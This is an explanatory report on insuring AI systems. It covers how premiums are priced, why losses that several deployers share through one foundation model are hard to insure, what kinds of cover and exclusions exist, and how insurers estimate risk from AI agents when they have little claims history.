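# Insurance and Financing for AI Systems: Redundancy, Correlated Losses and Catastrophic Risk

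## How does an insurer price a risk, and when does it refuse?

Insurance for AI systems pays for losses that those systems cause or suffer. A hospital's software may rank a heart attack as a minor complaint, or the model behind an online shop may stop working and lose the shop a day's sales. Most corporate policies in force do not mention AI, and buyers and insurers have generally assumed that they cover it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a few specialist insurers now sell cover that names AI, while many of the largest insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their standard policies. Both moves follow from the way insurers price any risk.

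A hospital group might use an AI system for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A nurse enters the symptoms, and the system uses them and the medical record to place the patient in the queue. The system is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that companies use to build many products. The company that supplies the model is the *provider*. The hospital group is the *deployer*, a business that uses an AI system in its work, and deployers are the usual buyers of AI insurance. Triage has to continue when a data centre loses power, so the group might pay two companies to run separate copies of the system. Each company is an *operator*, an organisation that runs one of the redundant copies or components. The two operators may still rely on a single provider if both copies use the same model.

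### The parts of a premium

The price of a policy has to cover what the insurer expects to pay out, what it costs to run the business, and what it costs to keep money ready for bad years:

premium = expected loss + expenses + (capital held × cost of capital)

Expected loss is the probability of a loss times its size, summed over all the losses a policy covers. If the hospital group has a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim, and no other exposure, its expected loss is $10,000 a year.

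An insurer's expenses include selling the policy, examining the buyer and checking claims. *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (Gollier, 2005) puts them at up to 30% of the premium in lines such as car insurance, compared with 2% or 3% in financial markets. An insurer has to assess each driver or hospital, whereas a share in a company is the same for everyone who buys it.

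Insurers hold capital because losses vary from year to year, and an insurer that held only enough to cover the expected loss would run short in many years. Jaffee, in *Commentary* (2006), summarises the textbook account, in which premiums cover the expected loss and capital covers anything above it. Investors supply that capital, and the yearly return they want on it is the cost of capital. How much capital an insurer holds depends on how bad a year it means to survive. The European Union's solvency rules use a 1-in-200 year, meaning a year with only a 0.5% chance of a worse one.

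Actuaries sometimes divide the premium into expected losses, a loading for fluctuations around them, a further loading for the chance that the estimate is wrong, and expenses (Biener and Eling, 2012, *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*). The loading for a wrong estimate is small in car insurance and can be large for anything new. An insurer whose best guess is a 1% chance of a claim, but who thinks 3% is plausible, will charge more than if it knew the chance was 1%.

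The contract also leaves part of the loss with the policyholder through a retention and a limit. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears, and the limit is the most the policy will pay. With a retention of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million, the hospital group would collect $900,000 on a $1 million claim. On a $20 million claim it would collect $5 million and have to cover the other $15 million some other way. Retentions spare the insurer small claims, which cost a lot to process relative to their size. Gollier cites a 1965 result by the economist Kenneth Arrow that if the insurer's costs depend only on the expected payout, the best contract for the buyer is full cover above a retention.

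Insurers also buy insurance against their own losses, called reinsurance. It lets them pass on concentrated exposures and place the largest risks with those best able to bear them, as Cutler and Zeckhauser explain in their work on reinsurance design.

Buyers' behaviour can push the price up further. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The insured hospital group, for example, might stop paying a senior nurse to double-check the rankings. A retention helps because the group still bears part of each loss. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want insurance most. A group that has watched its system misjudge chest pain will want cover more than a group whose system works well, and the insurer may not be able to tell them apart. Gollier describes how this can ruin a market. If the insurer charges everyone the average price,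 its safest customers find that too expensive and leave. The average risk of those who stay then rises, so the insurer has to raise the price.

There are already hints of adverse selection in insurance for AI. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, and found more demand for cover among businesses that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures with it. This could mean that heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer that can see how much a customer uses AI can charge for it. Adverse selection becomes a problem when the insurer can't see what makes one customer riskier than another, such as whether anyone at the hospital still reads the rankings before acting on them. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers make model audits and incident reports a condition of the policy.

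### Why independence matters

An illustrative insurer has 1,000 customers like the hospital group, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Capital costs 8% a year, and the insurer wants to survive a 1-in-200 year. The example ignores expenses.

Suppose the losses are independent, so that a claim at one hospital makes a claim at another no more likely. One claim might arise because a nurse types in the wrong symptom, and another because a record in a different city is out of date. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million, but the number might be six in some years and fourteen in others. In a 1-in-200 year, claims total about $19 million. Premiums cover the first $10 million, so the insurer needs $9 million of capital to cover the rest. Holding that capital costs $720,000 a year, or $720 per policy, which brings the premium before expenses to about $10,720.

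Suppose instead that all 1,000 hospital groups run their triage on one model, and that the only risk is a defect in that model. The defect has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, and when it does, every group loses $1 million. Each group's expected loss is still $10,000, but the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The insurer has to be ready for that loss, because a 1-in-100 event is more frequent than a 1-in-200 event. That takes $990 million of capital on top of the $10 million in premiums, at a cost of $79.2 million a year. The premium before expenses comes to about $89,200 per group.

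Few hospitals would pay $89,200 a year for $1 million of cover, because a group that saved that amount itself every year would have the $1 million in a little over eleven years.

Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes, and one formula covers the range. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. Let n be the number of policies, and let r be the correlation between the losses on any two of them: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always strike together. Then:

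spread of the average loss per policy = σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

The variance of the insurer's total loss (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of σ² for each of the n policies and rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different policies. Dividing this variance by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy, and the square root of that is the average's standard deviation. As n grows, the contribution from individual policies shrinks towards zero, but the contribution from pairs does not, because the number of pairs grows about as fast as n². The standard deviation therefore approaches σ√r, and adding policies cannot bring it below that.

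In the example σ is about $99,500, which gives these spreads:

| Number of policies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $14,000 | $99,500 |
| 1,000 | $3,150 | $10,400 | $99,500 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $10,000 | $99,500 |
| Without end | $0 | $9,950 | $99,500 |

In the middle column, the correlation is only 0.01, which an insurer could easily miss in a few years of claims, yet 10,000 of these policies are no steadier than 100 independent ones. In general, a pool with correlation r is never steadier than 1/r independent policies, however large it grows. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call these small correlations *micro-correlations*, which are harmless individually but dangerous in aggregate. Jaffee notes that the capital an insurer needs per policy approaches zero as a pool of independent risks grows, but that with correlated risks the insurer always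 needs some capital per policy.

When losses are independent, an insurer usually becomes steadier as it takes on more of other people's uncertainty. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, explains this apparent paradox in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984) with the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent losses settles close to its expected value. Reinsurers spread their business across national borders for the same reason, since a hurricane in Florida does no damage in Australia. However, a defect in an AI model that hospitals use in both places could cause losses in both.

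Correlation is an average over good and bad years, so a low correlation can hide a rare year of very large losses. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the shared defect has a yearly chance of just 1 in 10,000, and that each hospital's remaining risk is independent and brings its total to 1%. The correlation is then about 0.01. A 1-in-200 year costs about $19 million, as it did with full independence, so an insurer that relied on that figure would charge about $10,720 per hospital, even though it could lose $1 billion. If the chance of the shared defect rises above 1 in 200, the capital requirement jumps to nearly $1 billion. Insurers therefore also track *accumulation*, the total they could owe on all their policies from one event, whatever its probability.

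Kousky and Cooke use the term *tail dependence* for losses that are nearly unrelated in ordinary years but occur together in extreme ones. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurers received claims on kinds of policy that earlier catastrophes had barely affected, including life insurance and cover for floating casinos. A separate difficulty is that some losses have fat tails, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size rises. In the most extreme cases the distribution has no finite average, and the mean of past claims keeps rising as the record gets longer, so past claims are a poor basis for a price. Jaffee adds that diversification can then increase the danger, so that holding half of each of two such risks is more dangerous than holding all of one. A policy limit caps the size of each claim but doesn't affect how many claims arrive at once.

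### When an insurer refuses

Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) set out nine criteria that insurers and economists still use to judge whether a private market can cover a risk. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. The table lists them in plain words, each with a question that an underwriter (the person who decides whether to offer a policy) might ask about the hospital group.

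| Criterion | What an insurer wants | A question about the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, independently, at a rate one can estimate | Do wrong rankings occur here and there, or everywhere on the same day? |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst event would not bankrupt the insurer | How many patients could one defect harm before anyone noticed? |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | What does one delayed diagnosis cost? |
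| Loss exposure | There are enough cases for averages to settle | How many hospitals use comparable systems? |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive | Can the insurer check that nurses still review the rankings? |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and the buyer can afford it | Would the group pay $89,200? |
| Cover limits | High enough to be worth buying, low enough to be safe to sell | What use is $5 million of cover against a $20 million judgment? |
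| Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not reward wrongdoing | Should a policy pay if managers knew of the defect? |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover and is reasonably stable | May the insurer pay a regulator's fine? |

Later work has adjusted Berliner's list. His fourth criterion was that losses happen often. Biener and Eling replaced it with a large pool of policies, arguing that very frequent losses are poor candidates for insurance because the cost of handling the claims cancels out the benefit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the criteria to six and lists independence separately, whereas Berliner included it under randomness. That seems better for AI, because the loss of independence alone multiplied the premium in the example by more than eight, and independence is easy to overlook when it is half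 of one criterion among nine.

Each of the nine criteria is a matter of degree. The Geneva Association (2023), a think tank funded by insurers, graded six emerging risks on them at three levels, and each risk received all three grades across the list. Ordinary cyber risks such as data breaches and ransomware got the same grade for randomness as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but a different grade for maximum possible loss. Such grading relies on judgment. Jia and colleagues, who marked generative AI down mainly for the size of its possible losses and for how little of a customer's AI use insurers can see, called their own grading inherently subjective.

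Gollier's more basic objection is that a list of a risk's properties cannot settle whether someone will insure it. Lloyd's of London once covered the risk of someone capturing the Loch Ness monster. Insurers covered the European rocket Ariane 5 without data on how often it failed, and Jaffee notes that telecommunications satellites were insured from their first launch. Yet nobody sells insurance against divorce, despite excellent statistics on it, presumably because the policyholder has too much control over whether it happens. Gollier therefore defines a risk as uninsurable when, given the economic environment, no transfer of it would leave both buyer and seller better off, and as partly uninsurable when the two can carry out only part of a mutually beneficial transfer.

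Satellite insurance is an encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that insurers don't need a long record of claims to price a risk. But the precedent is limited, because a satellite has a known value and usually fails by itself, so an insurer that misjudges the odds usually pays for only one.

"Uninsurable" usually means "not at a price and limit both sides accept". The same risk can be uninsurable for one company and not for another. Hammond observed in *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* that some cover is available only at a high price and perhaps from only a few sellers. In 2005 the president of the American insurer Allstate told the *Wall Street Journal* that the industry exists for "things that happen with great frequency and don't cost that much money", and that rare, enormous losses were a job for the federal government. Jaffee, who quotes the remark, suspects that managers'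 interests play a part, since a manager who bankrupts a company with one catastrophe also loses a career. Warren Buffett's insurance companies did take on such a risk in 1996, when they pledged several billion dollars to reinsure earthquake losses in California.

Berliner points out that an insurer can also take on new risks if it chooses its policies better or buys suitable reinsurance, because either step lowers its chance of ruin.

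The insurer with 1,000 hospitals on one model could cut the limit from $1 million to $100,000. The worst year would then cost $100 million, which it might survive, but the premium would fall only in proportion, to $8,920, so each dollar of cover would cost as much as before. Spreading the policies across models would help more. If the hospitals used ten models, 100 hospitals to each, and each model had an independent 1% chance of a defect, a 1-in-200 year would bring one defect and cost $100 million. The premium before expenses would then be $17,200 for the full $1 million of cover. But the insurer can't arrange this by itself, because hospitals choose their own models, and the saving depends entirely on different models failing independently. If most hospitals prefer the same model, the insurer must either charge a price that few will pay or add an *exclusion*, a clause that removes that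 kind of loss from the policy.

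## Which AI losses can be insured today?

Whether insurance pays for an AI loss depends first on how the policy treats AI. *Affirmative cover* expressly includes AI losses. *Silent cover* neither expressly includes nor excludes them, so the insurer may have to pay for risks it never priced. An exclusion removes AI losses from the cover. In December 2026, most companies still rely on silent cover. They can buy affirmative cover on top, usually with a limit of no more than $50 million, but insurers may add an exclusion to their existing policies at the next renewal.

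### Affirmative cover

The main affirmative products differ in what makes them pay. The table draws on CSIS and Leung and colleagues.

| Product | What triggers payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system misses an accuracy or error target agreed in advance | Varies by guarantee |
| Armilla | A model's errors, false statements or poor performance make the policyholder liable | $25 million |
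| AIUC | An AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) invents facts, infringes copyright or leaks data | $50 million |
| Testudo | Someone brings a legal claim over the policyholder's generative AI | CSIS gives no figure |
| CFC | A loss falls under one of seven ordinary kinds of policy whose wording now names AI | CSIS gives no figure |

Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, which works like a product guarantee backed by an insurer. Suppose the company that sells the hospital group its triage software guarantees that the software will rank at least 95% of heart attacks as urgent. If it ranks only 91% as urgent, the seller owes the group what it promised, and Munich Re covers the seller. The group doesn't have to show that a patient was harmed. Jia and colleagues note that Munich Re also insures companies directly against their own losses from AI failures, again without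 anyone bringing a legal claim.

Armilla, AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) and Testudo sell liability insurance, which covers claims that others make against the policyholder. Testudo's policy is *claims-made*, so it covers claims made during the policy period. All three are new managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Much of the capital behind the policies comes from the established insurance market. Armilla's backers, for example, are Chaucer and Axis Capital, which both operate at Lloyd's of London.

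In June 2026, CFC, a specialist insurer in the same market, added AI cover to policies it already sold. With this approach, the buyer doesn't have to work out where the ordinary policy stops and the AI policy starts.

Some affirmative cover applies to fewer companies than its name suggests. Since October 2024 the insurer AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy that covers tampering with training data, using material without permission and breaching the EU's AI Act. CSIS points out that it covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can inspect a model that the customer controls, but most customers don't control one.

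According to CSIS, specialist AI insurance products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. Either limit would cover the $20 million judgment against the hospital group in the earlier example, but might not cover a large class action.

Jia and colleagues' assessment of generative AI helps explain these low ceilings. On each of Berliner's nine criteria, they graded it green (minimal challenges), yellow (some challenges) or red (a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models). It did worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. By CSIS's count, five of the other six criteria were yellow and one was green. Jia and colleagues were less worried about how often losses occur. Data are scarce now, but they expect enough claims in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

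Insurers still sell cover despite a red grade, but they rely on low limits and inspections to do it, so buyers with large exposures get only part of the cover they need.

The red grade for average loss may also depend on how broadly one defines the risk. CSIS's examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false answer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are different kinds of loss, and no insurer would have to cover both in one policy. Losses from electricity would show a similar spread if they were all grouped together. An insurer that covered only chatbots' wrong answers to customers would probably face a much narrower range.

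The same assessment is more favorable to older, narrower AI. A system that only classifies or predicts has a defined task, and an insurer can test how well it performs. Some triage software is of this kind and computes a risk score from a fixed set of measurements, but the hospital group's system uses a foundation model and can produce text that nobody anticipated.

Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 buyers. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Cybersecurity was their main worry, ahead of liability to customers and suppliers. About 35% had already seen inaccurate or misleading output.

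These figures probably overstate the demand. The survey included only people whose organisations already used generative AI and who had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, so the 90% does not describe businesses in general. Interest was lower among firms with fewer than 50 employees, under 40% of which said they would pay the extra 10%. Respondents could also say they would pay without having to buy anything. If losses are correlated, the cover could cost much more than an extra 10%.

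### Silent cover

Insurers have dealt with silent cover before, in the form of "silent cyber" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Property and liability policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had never considered, most painfully after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. Lloyd's then told its insurers to explicitly include or exclude cyber losses, starting with property insurance.

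According to Leung and colleagues, silent AI cover raises a harder question than silent cyber cover did, because AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or only part of the background. Suppose the hospital group's system ranks a heart attack as indigestion, a nurse accepts the ranking, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer might call that professional negligence, a defective product or, if someone had tampered with the system, a cyberattack. Each description falls under a different policy, perhaps from a different insurer, and each insurer has a reason to prefer a description that makes another insurer pay.

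Losses from one event can also fall under different policies. Leung and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who uses a fake video of an executive to get an employee to transfer money. The insurer Coalition sells a policy add-on that covers the cost of responding to such a deepfake. Recovering the transferred money still depends on the victim company's crime policy, and insurers disagree about whether AI-generated content counts as a direct communication.

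Traditional liability policies that don't mention AI may still cover AI losses because they don't exclude them, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Buyers seem to count on this. When Jia and colleagues surveyed companies in February 2025, before the standard exclusions existed, more than 60% of those with over 50 employees believed that their insurance already covered generative AI.

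A table that Jia and colleagues adapted from the insurance broker Aon shows how uneven the older cover is. It sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. Cover is available in 10 of the 112 combinations and limited in 19. In the other 83 the policy excludes the loss unless the buyer adds customised cover. (CSIS, reprinting the table, counts 13, 9 and 90.)

The 83 gaps make cover look worse than it is, because they include losses a policy was never meant to cover. Nobody buys an employment policy to cover patent infringement, for example, with or without AI. Nine of the 14 losses are covered by at least one of the eight policies, including discrimination, privacy breaches and business interruption. Two more, bodily injury and damage to physical property, get only limited cover, under product liability, general liability and cyber policies. None of the eight policies covers the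 remaining three: market manipulation, autonomous weapons and the loss of financial assets, which requires a separate crime policy.

In a July 2026 report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and unpriced. CSIS, which cites the estimate, does not explain how AIUC reached it. AIUC sells the affirmative cover that would replace silent cover, so it benefits if the figure alarms insurers and their customers.

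It is plausible that most of the exposure is in ordinary commercial policies, since insurers wrote most policies in force before companies used agents much, and few specialist policies exist. The percentage depends on what AIUC counted as exposure. If it added up the limits of every policy that might cover an agent's mistake, the share was almost bound to be very high, because the ordinary commercial insurance market is much larger than the specialist one. An estimate of expected losses would be more useful, but it would require knowing how often agents cause claims, and insurers have little data on that.

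### Exclusions

In the United States the main exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO writes standard wording for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Insurers could attach three new forms to these policies from January 2026. Jergler gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
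- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

All three are optional, and the effect of each depends on the definition of generative AI and on the words "arising out of". ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses". The hospital group's triage system meets this definition. An older system that only outputs a risk score might also meet it, if a court accepts that a score is a response.

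An AI exclusion could apply even when the loss has only a slight connection to AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) includes an example from Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. A builder uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

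The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, with a form that CSIS quotes as excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates it. If a patient's lawyer alleged that AI played a part, the insurer could invoke the exclusion even if the allegation was wrong. Berkley has filed broad exclusions for general, directors' and professional liability.

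Insurers and their lawyers disagree about whether such exclusions are good for the market. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Jergler that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all, while an exclusion lets the insurer keep covering everything else. But McMullin thinks so many businesses use AI that a policy with a sweeping exclusion becomes hard to sell, and some insurers may prefer to charge for the risk. The broker Marsh has an interest in policies that clients will buy, and its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad, as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

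Insurers usually have to file new policy wording with state regulators. Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The number of insurers is far smaller, because one company that files in every state creates dozens of records. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

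Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by The Information that they had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), by the American insurance agents' association Big "I", gives a lower approval rate of just over 41% for January to April 2026, with under 1% refused. Its figures come from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings.

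The two figures may cover different insurers and periods, and many of Insuraviews' filings were presumably still waiting for a decision. Regulators approved more than 97% of those they had decided on. They refused filings for reasons such as overly broad wording, a missing definition of generative AI, or a conflict with a state's AI law.

Approval only gives an insurer the right to use a form. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which underwriters may attach to some customers' policies and leave off others. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. The title of a later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), goes beyond its evidence, because the 2,369 records in force are filings, not policies. The number of policies with an exclusion could be far higher, since one form can be attached to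 many policies, or it could be low if insurers are choosing not to use the forms.

In July, Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting the ISO forms, and McMullin expected this to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. Later reports suggest that use is growing. In October, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) described brokers urging businesses to check their cover. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

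According to Insuraviews, insurers filed about 40% of the generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies. These policies start to pay when a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath them. A company could therefore still be covered for the first few million dollars of an AI loss but not for anything above that.

Verisk confirmed on July 10, 2026 that ISO was drafting exclusions aimed specifically at agents. CSIS's paper, which covers events into August, mentions no finished wording. Big "I" reports that in a growing number of filings, insurers already use their own definitions of generative AI, which include autonomous agents.

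When ISO removed cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent for AI among *admitted* products, which meet a state's full licensing and filing rules. Several specialist AI policies are sold in the *surplus lines* market, which is less regulated and covers unusual risks. Leung and colleagues caution that this affects how well buyers are protected if the insurer fails.

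### How the three compare

Leung and colleagues tried to map all three kinds of position. They listed 55 threats, from false output to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy, and six exclusions or families of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from product pages, regulatory filings and the trade press, with AI models helping to find sources. They coded a combination as affirmative if a product page named the threat, and as silent if the only evidence was a single press report. They discussed disagreements and took the more cautious reading when they could not agree.

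| Position | Cells | Share of all cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not relevant or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues warn against concluding from their matrix that insurers cover about half of AI risks. The matrix records what insurers advertise, and a contract may cover less than the product page describes. They expect that coding from policy wording would give a substantially smaller affirmative share. They also had no claims data, since none of the affirmative products has a published record of losses.

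The choice of products also raises the affirmative share, because more than half of the 26 are in the matrix because they cover AI. The cells also don't reflect the size of a product's market. AIUC's policy accounts for 44 affirmative cells, while the ISO forms, which any American insurer that uses ISO wording can adopt, account for three excluded cells. The 52.7% is therefore a share of the combinations on a list, and it could stay the same even if every large insurer attached the ISO exclusion. That may be why it seems inconsistent with the experience of the law firm Fenwick, which finds that insurers resolve the ambiguity more often with exclusions than with affirmative cover. The 52.7% is also compatible with AIUC's 90%, which concerns how much insurers could lose.

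The matrix is better evidence of what insurers choose to specialise in. Leung and colleagues compared it with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between the two. Seven products cover *model drift*, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes from what its training data described, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because a slow decline rarely makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure it, whereas fraud depends on a criminal deceiving an employee.

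### What the hospital group could buy

For harm to patients, the hospital group would first claim on its medical malpractice insurance. This is the cover that matters most to the group, but the two broadest surveys of the market, Aon's table and the matrix, both omit it. If the malpractice policy does not mention AI, the group has a reasonable case for cover, because a nurse's error in accepting a wrong ranking is similar to an error in making one. If the insurer has added an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, the group probably has no cover for that claim. Its general liability policy would not help either if CG 40 47 is attached.

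The group could then ask Armilla for up to $25 million of cover or AIUC for up to $50 million, if it passed their checks. It should make sure the policy covers bodily injury, because a hospital's largest claims come from injured patients, while public descriptions of these products mention errors, false output, copyright and leaked data. It should also settle in advance which policy pays first if both the malpractice insurer and the AI insurer accept the claim. AXA XL's addition probably wouldn't help, because the group uses a provider's model that it doesn't control.

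A cyber policy is the natural way to insure against leaked patient records and income lost when the system goes down, and Aon's table lists both as available under one. The group would still need to check whether the policy pays when the provider is at fault and the hospital's own computers are working. If the system acts as an agent and changes records itself, the group would also need to check how the policy defines "user". CSIS notes that a policy which defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what an agent does. Cyber insurers were already revising their policies for agents in August, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

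The group could protect itself against a gradual loss of accuracy by asking the software's seller for a performance guarantee backed by Munich Re. The guarantee would pay if the system missed its target, but a patient harmed by one of the system's errors would still have a separate claim against the hospital.

The group would struggle to insure a very large judgment. A $100 million award would exceed the combined limits of Armilla and AIUC, and insurers have filed the most exclusions for the excess policies that would normally cover the remainder. The group also could not count on keeping its current cover, because commercial policies usually run for a year and an insurer with an approved exclusion can add it at the next renewal.

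## How do insurers price AI systems with so little claims history?

An insurer quoting for the hospital group's triage system has very few past claims from which to estimate how often the system will cause losses and how large they will be. Scarratt, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, told a panel that insurers could study the lawsuits and work out their frequency and severity, or they could "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them", according to The Royal Gazette. Published pricing methods combine the two approaches.

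### Rating by exposure

Exposure rating starts with how much activity could go wrong, then multiplies it by how often it does and what that costs. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report behind the 90% estimate for silent cover, give a schematic version for AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

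Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The system and sector terms raise the price for riskier designs and industries. The accumulation term adds a charge for losses that hit many customers at once.

Suppose the hospital group sees 2,000 heart attacks a year and the system ranks 4% of them, or 80, too low. (These figures, like the others for the hospital group, are invented.) If nurses catch nine in ten of these errors, eight reach patients. If one in 20 of those leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $300,000, the group can expect 0.4 claims and $120,000 in losses a year.

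If the hospital let the system order the queue without a nurse's check, all 80 errors would reach patients and the expected loss would be $1.2 million, with the same software and the same error rate. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, therefore treats autonomy as a "first-order rating variable". Zhu sorts systems into five levels:

- assistants that only produce text or advice
- copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve
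- agents that act on digital systems by themselves
- groups of agents that share out a task
- agents that control physical equipment

Within a level, the price should depend on what the customer lets the system do, such as make payments, change records or refuse a loan. Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's revenue, which doesn't capture this. Trout and colleagues would prefer usage data from the provider, such as the number of requests a customer sends to the model, much as some car insurers collect driving data. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that insurers may underwrite and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective.

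The formula makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. If an insurer takes the probability of failure from a test of the finished system, that figure already reflects the system's safeguards, so a discount for them would make the policy too cheap. A discount makes sense only for a safeguard the test left out, such as the nurses.

The accumulation term is harder to set. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, the multiplier would have to be 1.07 if the losses were independent and 8.92 if they came from one shared defect, and the rest of the formula gives an underwriter no basis for choosing between them. Much of an AI premium can depend on a single multiplier like this. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies adopting AI and calculates the premium from expected loss, a load for stress losses and expenses, with a pricing multiplier of 2.95 that also has to cover the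 cost of capital.

### Borrowed claims and scenarios

Zhu's pricing framework, which contains no equations, requires five kinds of evidence. An insurer would list what the customer's systems do and may do, check how well the controls work, collect plausible loss scenarios, estimate the cost of each from similar claims, and map which customers depend on the same suppliers.

The cost of a claim is the easiest figure to estimate from existing claims data. A patient whose heart attack goes untreated suffers the same harm whether a nurse or a model gave it too low a priority, so malpractice claims are a reasonable guide to the $300,000. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does.

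Claim frequencies are much harder to borrow from other kinds of insurance. Different nurses make different mistakes, but a model may repeat the same mistake for every patient with the same symptoms. Cyber claims also leave out some AI losses, because most start with an attacker or a breach. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can cause harm through flawed output even when it works as designed and nobody has attacked it.

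Public records of AI incidents don't supply the missing frequencies either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had disclosed to American investors. It could not observe costs, so an incident missing from a company's filings may have cost nothing or may have caused a loss the company never disclosed. The underlying databases also rely on media coverage, which favours large English-speaking companies. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deployers barely appear in that study, so it offers few comparisons for a hospital that uses someone else's model.

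Insurers need to know how much incidents cost and how much use produced them. Public incident databases rarely include exact costs, as Trout and colleagues point out, and a count of incidents doesn't show the amount of use. A hundred wrong answers would be alarming out of a thousand but remarkably good out of a billion.

More years of claims data would help AI insurers less than they help car insurers. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims involve systems that customers have already replaced. Zhu still wants insurers to label AI claims by cause from the start, because they learn nothing about AI from a claim filed under "cyber" or "professional liability."

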